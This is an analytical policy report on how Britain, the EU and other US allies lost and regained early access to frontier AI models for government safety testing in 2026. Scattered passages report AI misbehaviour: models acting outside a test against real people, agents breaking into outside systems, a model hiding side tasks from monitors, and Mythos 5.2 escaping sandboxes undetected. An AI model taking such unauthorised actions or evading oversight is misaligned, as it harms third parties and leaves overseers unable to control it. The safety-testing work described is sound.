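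"De facto licensing" describes June 2026 well. For 18 days Anthropic needed a licence to serve foreigners, and OpenAI then held back a finished model because officials asked. It is harder to judge whether the term describes what came later, since no developer is known to have refused a request and released a model anyway. The US government clearly could overrule a developer that, like Anthropic on 2 June, wanted to supply foreign partners, while no foreign government had a comparable power to make the developer continue.

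Ordinary releases may work differently. The June measures applied to a few models with unusually strong cyber abilities, and customers around the world kept using Anthropic's other models. In September ENISA received GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its publication, so the American review did not always cause a long wait. The June order also cannot explain every delay for foreign governments. The EU's wait for Mythos began on 7 April, when Anthropic was still drawing up the access list itself, three weeks before the first reports that the White House opposed wider access.

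## How the United Kingdom lost and regained its place

In September 2026, three months after Britain failed to win an exemption from the export controls, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until the US government had tested them. In October British ministers announced that the institute would keep its early access, and the institute tested the next Mythos model before Anthropic released it in November. Most accounts of the request and its withdrawal come from unnamed officials or from the British side.

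### Why Britain usually came second

Britain set up UK AISI in November 2023, and the institute describes itself as the first state-backed organisation of its kind. Stan (2026), in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, notes that Bloomberg calls it the best-funded government body that regularly tests frontier models. It has attracted strong technical staff despite paying less than private companies. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release. Ten other countries have set up similar bodies, often with British help.

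Developers therefore got skilled testing in return for sharing a model. The institute also produced measurements that other governments could use. In November 2025 it estimated that models' cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised that estimate to 4.7 months, The Decoder reported. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend.

Close ties with Washington also helped. In 2024, for example, the institute shared its Claude 3.5 Sonnet results with its American counterpart. But none of this gave Britain a right to early access, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri say the institute's way of working, which depends on seeing models before release, is under threat.

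### Mythos 5.1 goes to American organisations only

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September and said it was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations". By 10 September, the Financial Times had reported that UK AISI did not get the model before launch. People familiar with the matter told the newspaper that the decision had caused concern in Whitehall and at the institute (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*). Some British officials feared that American AI companies were becoming protectionist and aligning themselves with the Trump administration.

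The government was more diplomatic in public. A Cabinet Office spokesperson told ITPro that UK AISI still worked closely with Anthropic and would "continue to test the most advanced models".

Britain still had some access to the technology. On the same day, Anthropic released Fable 5.1, the same model with stronger safeguards, to the public, and UK AISI could presumably use it like any other customer. However, the institute did not get access before the launch or a version with fewer safeguards.

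The missing test mattered because Anthropic's own results for Mythos 5.1 were somewhat worrying. The company raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) from "very low" to "low", mainly because of recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. It also found that Mythos 5.1 was among its best models at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and at completing hidden side tasks undetected, which it took as weak evidence that the model might be harder to monitor. UK AISI had been studying this problem since May and was unusually well placed to check.

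Anthropic did not explain its decision at the time. One possible reason was an incident that UK AISI had made public on 4 August. The institute had asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network, and had deliberately left internet access on. In nine of 43 runs, the model acted outside the test in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). After that, a developer might hesitate to give testers its next model, or might resent the publicity.

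But the White House request, which emerged in late September, is a better explanation. The institute had also caught OpenAI's agents taking unauthorised actions, and OpenAI still gave it GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic also kept cooperating on the incident, and on 23 October it published its analysis of the nine runs alongside a separate report from the institute. By then the institute no longer left internet access on by default in its cyber tests.

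### The White House request

Politico reported on 24 September that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from UK AISI until the US government had tested them. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) attributes Politico's report to a senior administration official and another person familiar with the matter. A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day, but no named American official has confirmed it.

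According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), the official said the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. The official added that the request applied because the companies were American, and that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model".

Politico reported that Anthropic appeared to have complied so far. Nobody has published the date of the request, so the claim that Anthropic received it before 1 September is an inference. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, it wrote that it was coordinating with the US government to give more domestic and international partners access as quickly as possible, which gives the inference some support.

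The official's claim about a standing policy is harder to accept. The table compares it with what is known about the main 2026 models up to that point.

| Model | British testing | American testing | Fit with a rule that the US tests first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | Almost certainly before the announcement | Officials briefed; testing unknown | Only if a US agency had already tested it without saying so |
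| GPT-5.5, April | Before release | Before release | Possible; nobody has published which test came first |
| Mythos 5, June | Before release, including early checkpoints | Unknown | Unlikely |
| Mythos 5.1, September | Reportedly no access before release | Reportedly before release | Good |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | Before public release | Unknown | Only if the US had finished first |

Mythos 5 is the hardest case to reconcile with the official's claim that the United States always went first. UK AISI tested early checkpoints of the model, so a US agency would have had to test an even earlier version, probably one less like the version customers received.

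British testers had GPT-6 Astra before the public did, at about the time Anthropic was keeping Mythos 5.1 from them. The difference could be because American officials had already finished with Astra by then, or because OpenAI had shared it before the request arrived.

Little public evidence supports the official's statement as a claim about "every new frontier model", and it fits badly with the spring releases. The statement could still be accurate about a newer, narrower policy. Mythos 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra came out soon after officials finished the framework under the June executive order, which puts the federal government ahead of other trusted partners. The official may have been describing how the White House applied that framework, in which case Britain had to wait behind the United States like any other partner.

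A rule about who tests first also cannot explain why Britain was still waiting in late September. American organisations had by then been using Mythos 5.1 for more than three weeks, but the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that it still lacked access. Securing American systems could take much longer than testing a model, because companies and agencies have to find flaws and install patches. If the real condition was that those systems be secured first, the White House was asking Britain to wait indefinitely.

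### The request is withdrawn

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision. According to Reuters' summary of the story, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), American developers could again give UK AISI early access without coming into conflict with the administration. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters.

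The British government confirmed the next day that the institute would keep testing the most powerful models before release. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said Britain had worked closely with the United States to secure this. According to the Telegraph, Narayan had lobbied for the change himself. He partly credited a recent AI summit hosted by King Charles for ministers and technology executives.

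No published American account settles why American officials changed their minds. The British had an obvious reason to credit their own diplomacy. But the administration was also becoming more interested in oversight generally, and its new AI task force had said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents involving their models. American officials may also have valued the British tests, or they may have finished the work they wanted to do first.

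Narayan was "very confident" that Britain would be able to test the latest models, but he told Bloomberg that a country "reliant on someone else's technology" had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". In the same speech he announced a task force to protect government systems from AI-driven attacks. Two pilot projects had already used frontier AI to find more than 1,000 possible weak spots.

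Stan described the outcome as reversing an American move that had put White House checks first, which may overstate the change. Britain announced that it would test models before release, but American officials could still be testing them first and have agreed only to leave the British enough time before launch.

### Testing Mythos 5.2

Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, four weeks after Narayan's announcement. This time UK AISI had the model before release. The alignment part of the system card includes a section on UK AISI's testing, according to the contents list in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mythos 5.1's card had no such section.

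The institute's research also suggests that it regained real access. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, draws on the institute's testing of frontier models before deployment. It examines whether people and automated monitors can still catch AI agents doing something undesirable, and finds that many of the conditions this depends on are weakening.

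The institute tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with the safeguards off, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). In the most weakly protected of its simulated sandboxes, 45% of the model's escape attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of all runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of them (36% × 45%).

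These terms give Britain deep access compared with other foreign governments, but neither Anthropic nor the British government has said publicly when the institute received the model, how long it had, or whether American officials had to finish first. If the institute got the model only after the October announcement, it had at most 28 days before release. It is also unclear whether Britain ever received Mythos 5.1 with reduced safeguards.

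The institute's December results also cover a newer model, code-named DERWENT, whose developer the institute did not disclose. If DERWENT is an unreleased American model, British access has continued since Mythos 5.2, but a code name is weak evidence that it is one.

### Which explanation fits

The withholding of Mythos 5.1 is better described as a government policy that lasted a few weeks, at least in the form that shut Britain out, than as a single decision by Anthropic. When the Financial Times published its story, The Next Web suggested that it might be a single company decision and that the next launch would be the test. Britain did get Mythos 5.2, which by that test made Mythos 5.1 an exception. But Politico had already reported, two weeks after the Financial Times story, that the government had asked two companies to hold models back.

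That also weakens the British officials' theory that the companies had turned protectionist. OpenAI had complained publicly in June about restrictions that kept its models from global partners, and it let UK AISI test GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic may have been more cautious because the Commerce Department had forced it to withdraw two models that same month. Preston Byrne, an American lawyer, suggested that Britain would get earlier access if it did not regulate online speech as it does, but the administration official did not give this as a reason.

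The White House's stated aim of securing American systems first is reasonable for a short period, especially when a model can find flaws faster than people can fix them, but it fits this case poorly. The public already had Fable 5.1, and Anthropic was using Mythos 5.1 to power a security product available to all its enterprise customers. UK AISI wanted to test the model, and it is hard to see how a test by a close ally would have endangered American networks. The administration also dropped its request without announcing that those networks had become more secure. It may have had classified reasons, such as a flaw it wanted to fix before anyone else found it, but no official has mentioned one.

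Former OpenAI researcher Miles Brundage called the withholding a "worrying precedent". His concern was reasonable on safety grounds, because a capable group of testers missed a model whose developer had found new signs of risk. METR and several private firms did test Mythos 5.1, so it still received outside scrutiny. Mythos 5.2 came 69 days after 5.1. If cyber capabilities were still doubling every 4.7 months, they would have grown by about 40% in that time. Missing one model is a limited loss when new ones arrive quickly, but a longer ban would soon have left the institute's findings out of date.

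The campaigner Ed Newton-Rex argued that an institute that depends on companies volunteering "has no teeth", and that governments should make independent testing mandatory. A British law could let ministers punish a company for refusing to be tested. Such a law would have helped less in September, when the obstacle was a request from the company's home government. It also could not override an American export control like the one in June.

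The later record best supports the view that Britain was exposed because it relied on another country's technology. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a London think tank, made a strong version of this argument in September, calling the withholding "just the start of what is to come" and dismissing as "unserious" any British strategy that relied on UK AISI for more than two years. His prediction has not come true so far, since access returned within weeks. But Britain lost and regained its place through decisions in Washington, and it gained no new legal right. Narayan's caution about permanence in effect accepts the weaker version of McBride's argument.

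The question has since become part of a wider British debate about the institute. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, asked whether the institute was still fit for purpose as calls for regulation grew. The institute found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well in cyber tests as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Even if Washington cut off its access to closed models entirely, UK AISI could still use open-weight models to study similar abilities several months later, without needing anyone's permission.

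## How the European Union sought access

Unlike Britain, which lost its early access for several weeks in 2026, the European Union had no early access to begin with. Its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, waited up to 156 days to use a Mythos model. The US export controls of June were in force for only 18 of those days. The European Commission spent weeks before the controls asking for an invitation, and needed up to ten more weeks after they ended to turn the invitation into access.

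### A regulator without the model

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, the EU had a law covering frontier models but could not enforce it until August. However, the AI Office had been receiving information from developers and discussing compliance with them since August 2025, according to the European Commission. Lucilla Sioli, the Office's director, told the European Parliament's internal market committee on 6 May that her staff had analysed Mythos and found significant capabilities. But she confirmed that talks with Anthropic had not produced access, LaCasse reported in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. The analysis therefore presumably relied on documents and other people's tests.

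Anthropic did not attend that hearing, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. By 11 May the Commission had met the company four or five times. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that once the AI Office could enforce the law, the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos if needed.

The Commission was under pressure to act sooner. According to The Next Web, euro-area finance ministers, the European Central Bank and several member states had demanded access after learning that Mythos had found flaws in systems that European banks and governments use every day. Paul Timmers, a former Commission official who teaches at the Belgian university KU Leuven, told Schaefer that banks were alarmed because they are closely connected and still depend on ageing software, so an attack on one could spread to others. Large American banks were already using the model to look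 for such weaknesses.

Thirty members of the European Parliament from six political groups wrote in May to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology. They warned that EU cybersecurity rules were not ready for the new AI hacking tools and asked for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to get access.

### OpenAI makes an offer

OpenAI offered the EU access while Anthropic was still withholding it. George Osborne, a former British chancellor who runs OpenAI's work with governments, wrote to the Commission in May offering GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting software flaws. The offer covered the AI Office, national governments and businesses, and included security briefings by OpenAI's engineers. Osborne told Schaefer that AI companies "shouldn't be the sole arbiters of cyber safety".

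Reports at the time differed on whether the Commission already had the model. Schaefer wrote that OpenAI had shared it, while LaCasse described talks about access. The Commission welcomed only OpenAI's intention to provide the model, so it is safer to say that OpenAI offered it in May. By September, ENISA had received a later version, GPT-5.6-Cyber, according to Newman (2026) in *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*.

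OpenAI's offer made Anthropic's position harder to defend in Brussels, but it is unclear how free Anthropic was to make a similar offer. In late April, the White House had opposed expanding the list of Mythos users. Stéphanie Yon-Courtin, a French MEP, said that if Washington was limiting the EU's access, this raised "a fundamental issue for Europe's digital sovereignty".

### The invitation to ENISA

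Commission officials then travelled to San Francisco to learn more about Mythos and ask for access in person, a trip that Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026) had reported in advance. They met Anthropic on 29 May. According to people who spoke to Bloomberg, the company told the Commission that weekend that ENISA could join Project Glasswing. The visit may have helped, but two days later Anthropic announced that it was expanding the project to about 150 more organisations, a step it had probably been preparing for some time.

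Before ENISA could use the model, the EU had to set up a mechanism with suitable security safeguards, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. A source close to the talks told Agence Europe that the priority was to agree terms for secure access. The two sides were also negotiating how much access Anthropic would have to EU systems when European bodies used Mythos, according to a Financial Times story relayed in heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*.

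A government that uses a foreign company's model for defence may have to show the company its software and any flaws the model finds. Anthropic, which makes Mythos, must obey American orders, so European officials had reason to settle who could see and keep this information before they used Mythos to search their software.

### Did ENISA have Mythos in June?

Several accounts from June give the impression that ENISA was already using the model. *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), a commentary from the Brussels think tank CEPS, lists the agency among the organisations Anthropic had shared Mythos with. The Next Web included ENISA and NATO among the users that the export order of 12 June cut off, but the same article said ENISA was still in talks a few days earlier.

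ENISA did not have working access. One of its officials said so in early June, and on 1 July the Commission confirmed that the invitation "has not yet concretely materialized in effective access", according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026). The Commission had been negotiating for the agency and had no obvious reason to understate its progress. The order therefore interrupted a negotiation, and ENISA lost the prospect of access.

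The episode brought the US government openly into the talks. The Commission had been asking a company to grant access voluntarily, but in June EU officials also had to raise the matter with the White House. No published evidence shows that the EU obtained an exemption through these talks before the Commerce Department lifted the controls for everyone.

The table divides ENISA's wait into stages, counting from the announcement of Mythos Preview and treating 31 May as the date of the invitation.

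| Stage | Dates in 2026 | Length |
|---|---|---|
| No invitation | 7 April to 31 May | 23 + 31 = 54 days |
| Negotiating terms | 31 May to 12 June | 12 days |
| Export controls in force | 12 June to 30 June | 18 days |
| From the end of the controls to confirmed access | 30 June to 10 September | 31 + 31 + 10 = 72 days |

The last stage is the longest, although it may have lasted less than 72 days because ENISA could have received the model before the Commission confirmed it. By then no published American rule prevented Anthropic from supplying the agency. American influence could still have delayed access, since Anthropic was consulting the US government about its foreign partners after the controls ended. The two sides had also not finished negotiating terms in June, which could explain much of the delay.

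Anthropic appeared before the Parliament's internal market committee on 14 July. The committee had asked for its head of public policy, Sarah Heck, but the company sent Donny Greenberg, a member of its technical staff. White reports in *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty* that Greenberg promised continued cooperation with the US government to find a sustainable framework for customers and governments around the world. That was unlikely to reassure MEPs who wanted a commitment to Europe. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch member, told Politico afterwards that Anthropic "doesn't care about Europe".

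### The Commission's action plan

On 7 July, a week after the controls ended, the Commission published its response to the new models. Member states and other EU institutions had been pressing for a strategy since April, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy. In the European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), officials complained that "non-transparent, foreign-led processes" often decide who can use frontier models. They proposed three measures on access and testing:

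- A European Blueprint for structured access, due by the end of 2026, would set out which European organisations should get models with strong cyber abilities, and under what security conditions.
- A secure testing platform, also due by the end of 2026, would let public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure try out AI tools on simulated networks.
- A European evaluation body, planned for 2027, would test models for cyber and other risks, including before release.

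The Blueprint addresses a weakness in how the EU had negotiated. In the spring, finance ministers, the central bank, MEPs and the Commission all asked for Mythos, and Regnier could not say which department would receive it. An agreed list of eligible bodies with known security standards would give a developer fewer reasons to delay. The Commission also wants two things it would have needed in 2026: early notice from developers about planned restricted releases, and a plan in case a company or a foreign government withdraws a model.

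But the Blueprint is only guidance and creates no new duties for developers, so Anthropic or OpenAI could agree with its criteria and still refuse access. Sioli told MEPs that the Blueprint would matter for relations with developers over "the choice of the trusted users". Under the June executive order, American officials already take part in that choice.

More basically, the testing platform would not supply Mythos to anyone who lacks it, because participants must bring their own access to a model and pay their own costs. It could help a power company that already has Mythos use it safely, and help others compare models that anyone can buy.

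The evaluation body may eventually make the most difference. Most of the leading organisations that test models before release are outside the EU. Harry Law, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, told Schaefer that the AI Office was "an unknown quantity" as a tester, while UK AISI had a proven record. Under the Code of Practice, developers already have to pass reports from outside evaluators to the AI Office. If developers chose a European body for this work, the Office would learn from people who had used the model. But developers could choose another evaluator, and the European body, planned for 2027, will need time to build its skills.

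### Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra arrive

On 10 September Regnier confirmed that ENISA had received Mythos 5 and was testing it, and that it already had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The New Indian Express quoted him as crediting "constructive engagement with Anthropic". The Commission has not said whether political pressure or its upcoming powers made a difference.

ENISA's place in Glasswing was voluntary, so The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* is misleading when it presents the agency's access as one of the first clear examples of the AI Act at work. The AI Office's power to evaluate models had taken effect less than six weeks earlier and might have encouraged Anthropic to settle, but the end of the export controls is at least as good an explanation.

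The model ENISA received was also already out of date. Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September to American organisations only, leaving ENISA without it, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. UK AISI was waiting for the same model at the time, so the EU was not singled out. But ENISA is not known to have received an assurance like the one Britain announced in October, and it is unclear whether the agency has since received Mythos 5.1 or its November successor, Mythos 5.2.

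Neither Anthropic nor the Commission has disclosed which configuration of Mythos 5 ENISA was testing, including whether its safeguards were reduced. ENISA has also not published results showing what it gained from either model.

### How the AI Office used its powers

On 24 August, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect, the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information and asked additional questions of those whose models pose systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

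Virkkunen told Euractiv that some developers of the most advanced models had received questions about security (*EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). The Commission asked how they prevented people or AI systems from stealing a model, how they monitored its use after release, and how much access they gave to outside evaluators. If the answers cover government testers, the AI Office may have learned officially how much more access Britain and the United States receive than the EU.

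Virkkunen did not name the companies. She said the Commission had not written to every developer, because it was already in close contact with some of them. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) put the number of companies in the dozens, but more than 30 of them received questions about copyright, so the security inquiry was probably smaller than that figure suggests.

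These requests were the Office's mildest formal power. A company that ignores a first request gets a second, and only then risks a fine. The Commission was also ready, at least on paper, to go further. Detailed rules for evaluating models entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. They cover the technical means by which developers must provide access and how independent experts are selected.

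On 11 September, the day after welcoming Anthropic's cooperation with ENISA, Regnier answered a journalist's question about the incidents in which OpenAI's agents broke into outside systems. He reminded developers that the Commission could restrict or even recall a model in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents.

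In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about safety incidents, including how many there had been and where they had affected the EU. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Several European nonprofits, joined by two MEPs and researchers such as Stuart Russell, had urged EU leaders to follow up the requests with evaluations and, where necessary, fines or removal from the market. They argued that the strictest duties depend too much on what developers declare about themselves.

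The AI Office has therefore used its power to ask questions. There is no public sign that it has also tested a model, though it could be doing so confidentially. A small staff is one likely reason for its caution. The enforcement team had 36 people when the powers took effect, according to The Next Web, and Fortune (2026) reported that the Office was adding 38 more. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the nonprofit Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

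### What Europeans disagreed about

Yon-Courtin wanted the EU to have Mythos "on equal terms", and 30 MEPs made a similar demand for ENISA in a letter. The main reason, given by Timmers, is that a developer that chooses who may use such a model creates a bottleneck and gains influence over everyone who needs it. The demand is fair, but in the spring the EU could not enforce it. ENISA obtained a model only when Anthropic agreed, and its access was equal only until the next release.

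CEPS put more faith in the law, arguing in a commentary that the AI Act already covers most of what the EU needs and that the AI Office should learn to evaluate dangerous cyber capabilities itself instead of trusting developers' assessments. Otherwise, it said, the EU would only be "queuing" for access to a threat aimed at its own infrastructure. This is a good argument for improving the AI Office's testing, but it is less convincing as a way to obtain restricted models. The Act may not apply to a model that a developer has kept off the European market, and a European fine could not make it lawful for an American company to break a US export order.

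Others wanted Europe to depend less on American companies. Sandro Gozi, an MEP from the same political group as Yon-Courtin, agreed that Europe needed access but said it could not rely on private companies or foreign decisions to understand its own weaknesses. The Commission adopted much of this view in the action plan, warning that others could "suddenly switch off" the systems Europe uses. It also acknowledged that building frontier models would take hundreds of billions of euros, mostly from private investors. The plan lists about €200 million of EU research money for AI in cybersecurity up to the end of the current budget. The two sums are for different purposes, but they show how far the EU is from having a substitute for Mythos. Mistral, the French company that comes closest, lags well behind the American developers.

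Some officials thought the debate paid too much attention to one model. At the hearing on 6 May, Hans de Vries, a former member of ENISA's management board, told MEPs that companies were already using less sophisticated models to find and patch flaws in their own systems. He expected a painful few years but no "doomsday". Despina Spanou, from the Commission's digital department, said governments should prepare for all such models and not forget basic protections.

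De Vries and Spanou were right that ENISA and others had useful work to do while they waited, because older models could already find many flaws. But Anthropic's Firefox experiment had shown that weaker models are a poor guide to what the strongest can do in an attack. A bank can use an older model to find flaws to patch, but a regulator that wants to know how fast attackers may soon move needs access to the new one.

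The delay was also long compared with the head start that early access gives. CEPS estimated that open models trail closed ones by about six months, close to UK AISI's finding, and saw that gap as the time defenders have to prepare. ENISA waited for most of a period that long, though it received a newer model than the one the Commission first asked for.

### National governments and Brussels

National governments also dealt with AI companies directly. Germany's cybersecurity agency held its own talks with Anthropic in April, weeks before ENISA received an invitation. OpenAI contacted member states separately when it made its offer to the Commission. French and German organisations were reportedly among those included in the June expansion of Glasswing, so some companies in the two countries may have used Mythos before any EU agency did.

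A large member state with a well-known cybersecurity agency may do better by negotiating alone, while a small one has more to gain from a common European request. In its plan, the Commission tries to keep large and small states together by offering to explore joint purchasing of access to frontier models and by including national authorities in the Blueprint.

France and the Commission both wanted European models after the export order. French leaders called on their government to speed up its support for Mistral, a French company, while the Commission favoured shared European projects and had chosen a consortium to build an open model in all 24 official EU languages. The Commission was also working with France and Germany on a joint research initiative, so the French and shared European efforts may complement each other, though they will still compete for computing power and private investment.

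Some member states also lagged behind the Commission on ordinary cybersecurity. Spanou wanted governments to carry out the rules they had already agreed, above all NIS2, a directive that sets security requirements for sectors such as energy, transport and health. At the time of the May hearing, 21 of the 27 member states had passed national laws to implement it. The other six could improve their defences by doing the same, without waiting for decisions from Anthropic, OpenAI or the White House.

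## How other US allies and partners responded

Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia announced access to Mythos on 2 or 3 June 2026, about 56 days after Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview. The European Commission confirmed a hundred days later that ENISA was testing a Mythos model. Singapore's government told parliament in May that it had no access and was preparing to manage without it. The United Arab Emirates asked for a say in how the United States controls such models.

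Most of this evidence is what ministers and agencies chose to say in public, where they speak partly to bargain. They may warn about dependence to seek better terms, or thank Washington to keep the terms already agreed. Governments also keep talks and access confidential. Before June, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, told senators that he could not say "whether we're in", according to the Senate of Canada's record. The lack of an announcement is therefore weak evidence that a government had no access.

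| Government or alliance | Access to Mythos | OpenAI's cyber-capable models | Body | Public response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Announced 2 June | GPT-5.5, by 2 June | Finance ministry negotiated | Thanked the US Treasury |
| South Korea | Confirmed 3 June | GPT-5.4-Cyber for some companies, by May | Korea Internet & Security Agency | Assessed the effect of the June export controls |
| Canada | Confirmed 2 June | None known | Canadian Centre for Cyber Security | Welcomed access, then warned about dependence |
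| Australia | Announced 3 June | None known | Recipient agency not named | Welcomed access |
| Singapore | None on 5 May; later access unknown | No special access known | – | Prepared for late access |
| United Arab Emirates | None known | None known | – | Asked for a part in designing controls |
| NATO | Reported in June but not confirmed | Confirmed 17 November | NATO Communications and Information Agency | Said it would compare suppliers |

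The table leaves out countries whose access is only a rumour. New Zealand, for example, may have received Mythos in June. The Australia Today's *Australian organisations get access to Anthropic's restricted AI model* cites a Financial Times report that access had reached the whole Five Eyes intelligence alliance. The same story is the basis for NATO's entry in the Mythos column.

### Japan's agreement with the US Treasury

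Japan negotiated with the US government as well as the company. At a meeting on 12 May, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told finance minister Satsuki Katayama that the Japanese government and Japanese companies would get Mythos within two weeks, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Seen Obtaining Access to Mythos AI Model Soon*. On 2 June, three weeks after the meeting, Katayama announced that the government and some financial institutions now had Mythos Preview. She thanked the American side for honouring "the commitment between the two countries", according to the transcript published by Japan's Financial Services Agency, *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki, Minister of Finance* (2026).

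Two weeks before that meeting, the White House had reportedly opposed Anthropic's plan to add about 70 organisations. Bessent then promised a foreign government access to a private company's model. Katayama described Anthropic as a private company "at least in principle", but added that the US government was taking the lead. She had a reason to overstate what her diplomacy had achieved, but Jiji reported the promise on 22 May, before it was fulfilled. In Japan's case, at least, US officials seem to have done more than receive a list from Anthropic.

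Katayama argued that finance needed early access because it depends on cross-border transactions, many of them instant payments between Japan and the United States. An attack on a large Japanese bank could therefore hurt American ones, which gave Washington its own reason to agree. Japan also requested access for other critical sectors.

Access did not mean that testing had started, and Katayama did not know when it would. Katayama also pointed out that few companies other than the largest American technology firms could do all of the testing themselves. Japanese banks would need help from the vendors that had built their systems. New partners also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements, so some of the June announcements may record admission to Project Glasswing more than use.

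Japan already had access to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and had started working with it. The public had been able to use that model since April, so Katayama presumably meant a version with fewer restrictions for approved defenders.

### South Korea, Canada and Australia

In April a South Korean lawmaker, Lee Haemin, complained that Britain had obtained Mythos through its AI institute while Korea was left out, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Actively Seeking Participation in "Project Glasswing"*. Without access to Mythos, the science ministry prepared by running simulated attacks with the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7, and planned to share the flaws with Korean experts. DigitalToday's *South Korea's ICT ministry eyes access to Anthropic's Mythos* reported in May that some Korean companies were also using GPT-5.4-Cyber through OpenAI's programme for approved defenders.

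On 3 June the ministry confirmed that the Korea Internet & Security Agency, which responds to cyber incidents, had gained access through Glasswing. Reuters added that Samsung Electronics, SK Hynix and SK Telecom were reportedly among the companies included.

Canada's access went to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, part of the country's signals intelligence agency. Solomon said the access would help defenders understand vulnerabilities and protect government services and critical infrastructure, according to BetaKit's *Canadian government gains access to Anthropic's powerful Mythos model*.

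Australia confirmed less about its access to Mythos. In April the Australian Signals Directorate, its cyber and signals intelligence agency, avoided a question about whether it had asked for the model, according to Information Age's *Claude Mythos AI spurs cyber warnings for Australian firms*. Cyber Daily reported that Anthropic briefed the Treasury and the Reserve Bank before offering access. In June Information Age's *Anthropic gives Mythos AI to Australia's cyber defenders* quoted the directorate welcoming the inclusion of the Australian government and private companies, but neither the directorate nor Anthropic named the recipients. Journalists working on Capital Brief's *Confusion reigns as corporate Australia waits for Mythos* asked nearly 40 companies and agencies whether they had the model, and none would confirm that they did.

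Ten days after the expansion, the US export order interrupted these arrangements. South Korea's government was "assessing the situation", according to The Asia Business Daily's *Export Controls on Mythos Impact Korea's Project Glasswing Participation*. The allies may have kept access to Mythos Preview, but they could no longer count on getting the next model.

Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney said on 14 June that the restrictions showed the danger of relying on a few American providers, according to Fortune's *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI* (2026). His government had welcomed its access to Mythos 12 days earlier. Even before the order, BetaKit had reported that a draft of Canada's AI strategy included plans for a "multilateral alliance" to give the country more autonomy in AI.

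### Singapore prepares for late access

On 5 May Tan Kiat How, a senior minister of state, told Singapore's parliament that the government did not have Mythos and knew of no local bank that did. He said the government does "not assume that we will always have early access" to every frontier model (transcript from Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI 2026). This is unusually good evidence, because Tan was answering a direct question in parliament and his answer did not make the government look good.

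Tan admitted that Singapore could not test the model itself. Officials relied on published evaluations, their own contacts with AI companies, and intelligence about attackers. They also worked with partners that had access. Singapore may also have received information indirectly through the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities of which it is a member. Anthropic reportedly agreed in mid-May to brief the board, according to Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026).

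He also argued that Mythos was part of a steady progression, because GPT-5.5 had comparable cyber abilities and was more widely available. He expected open-source models to catch up within months. Five days earlier, UK AISI had published results that broadly supported the comparison, so Singapore benefited from Britain's testing. But a defender using the public version of GPT-5.5, with all its safeguards, may not get as much from it as a government tester did.

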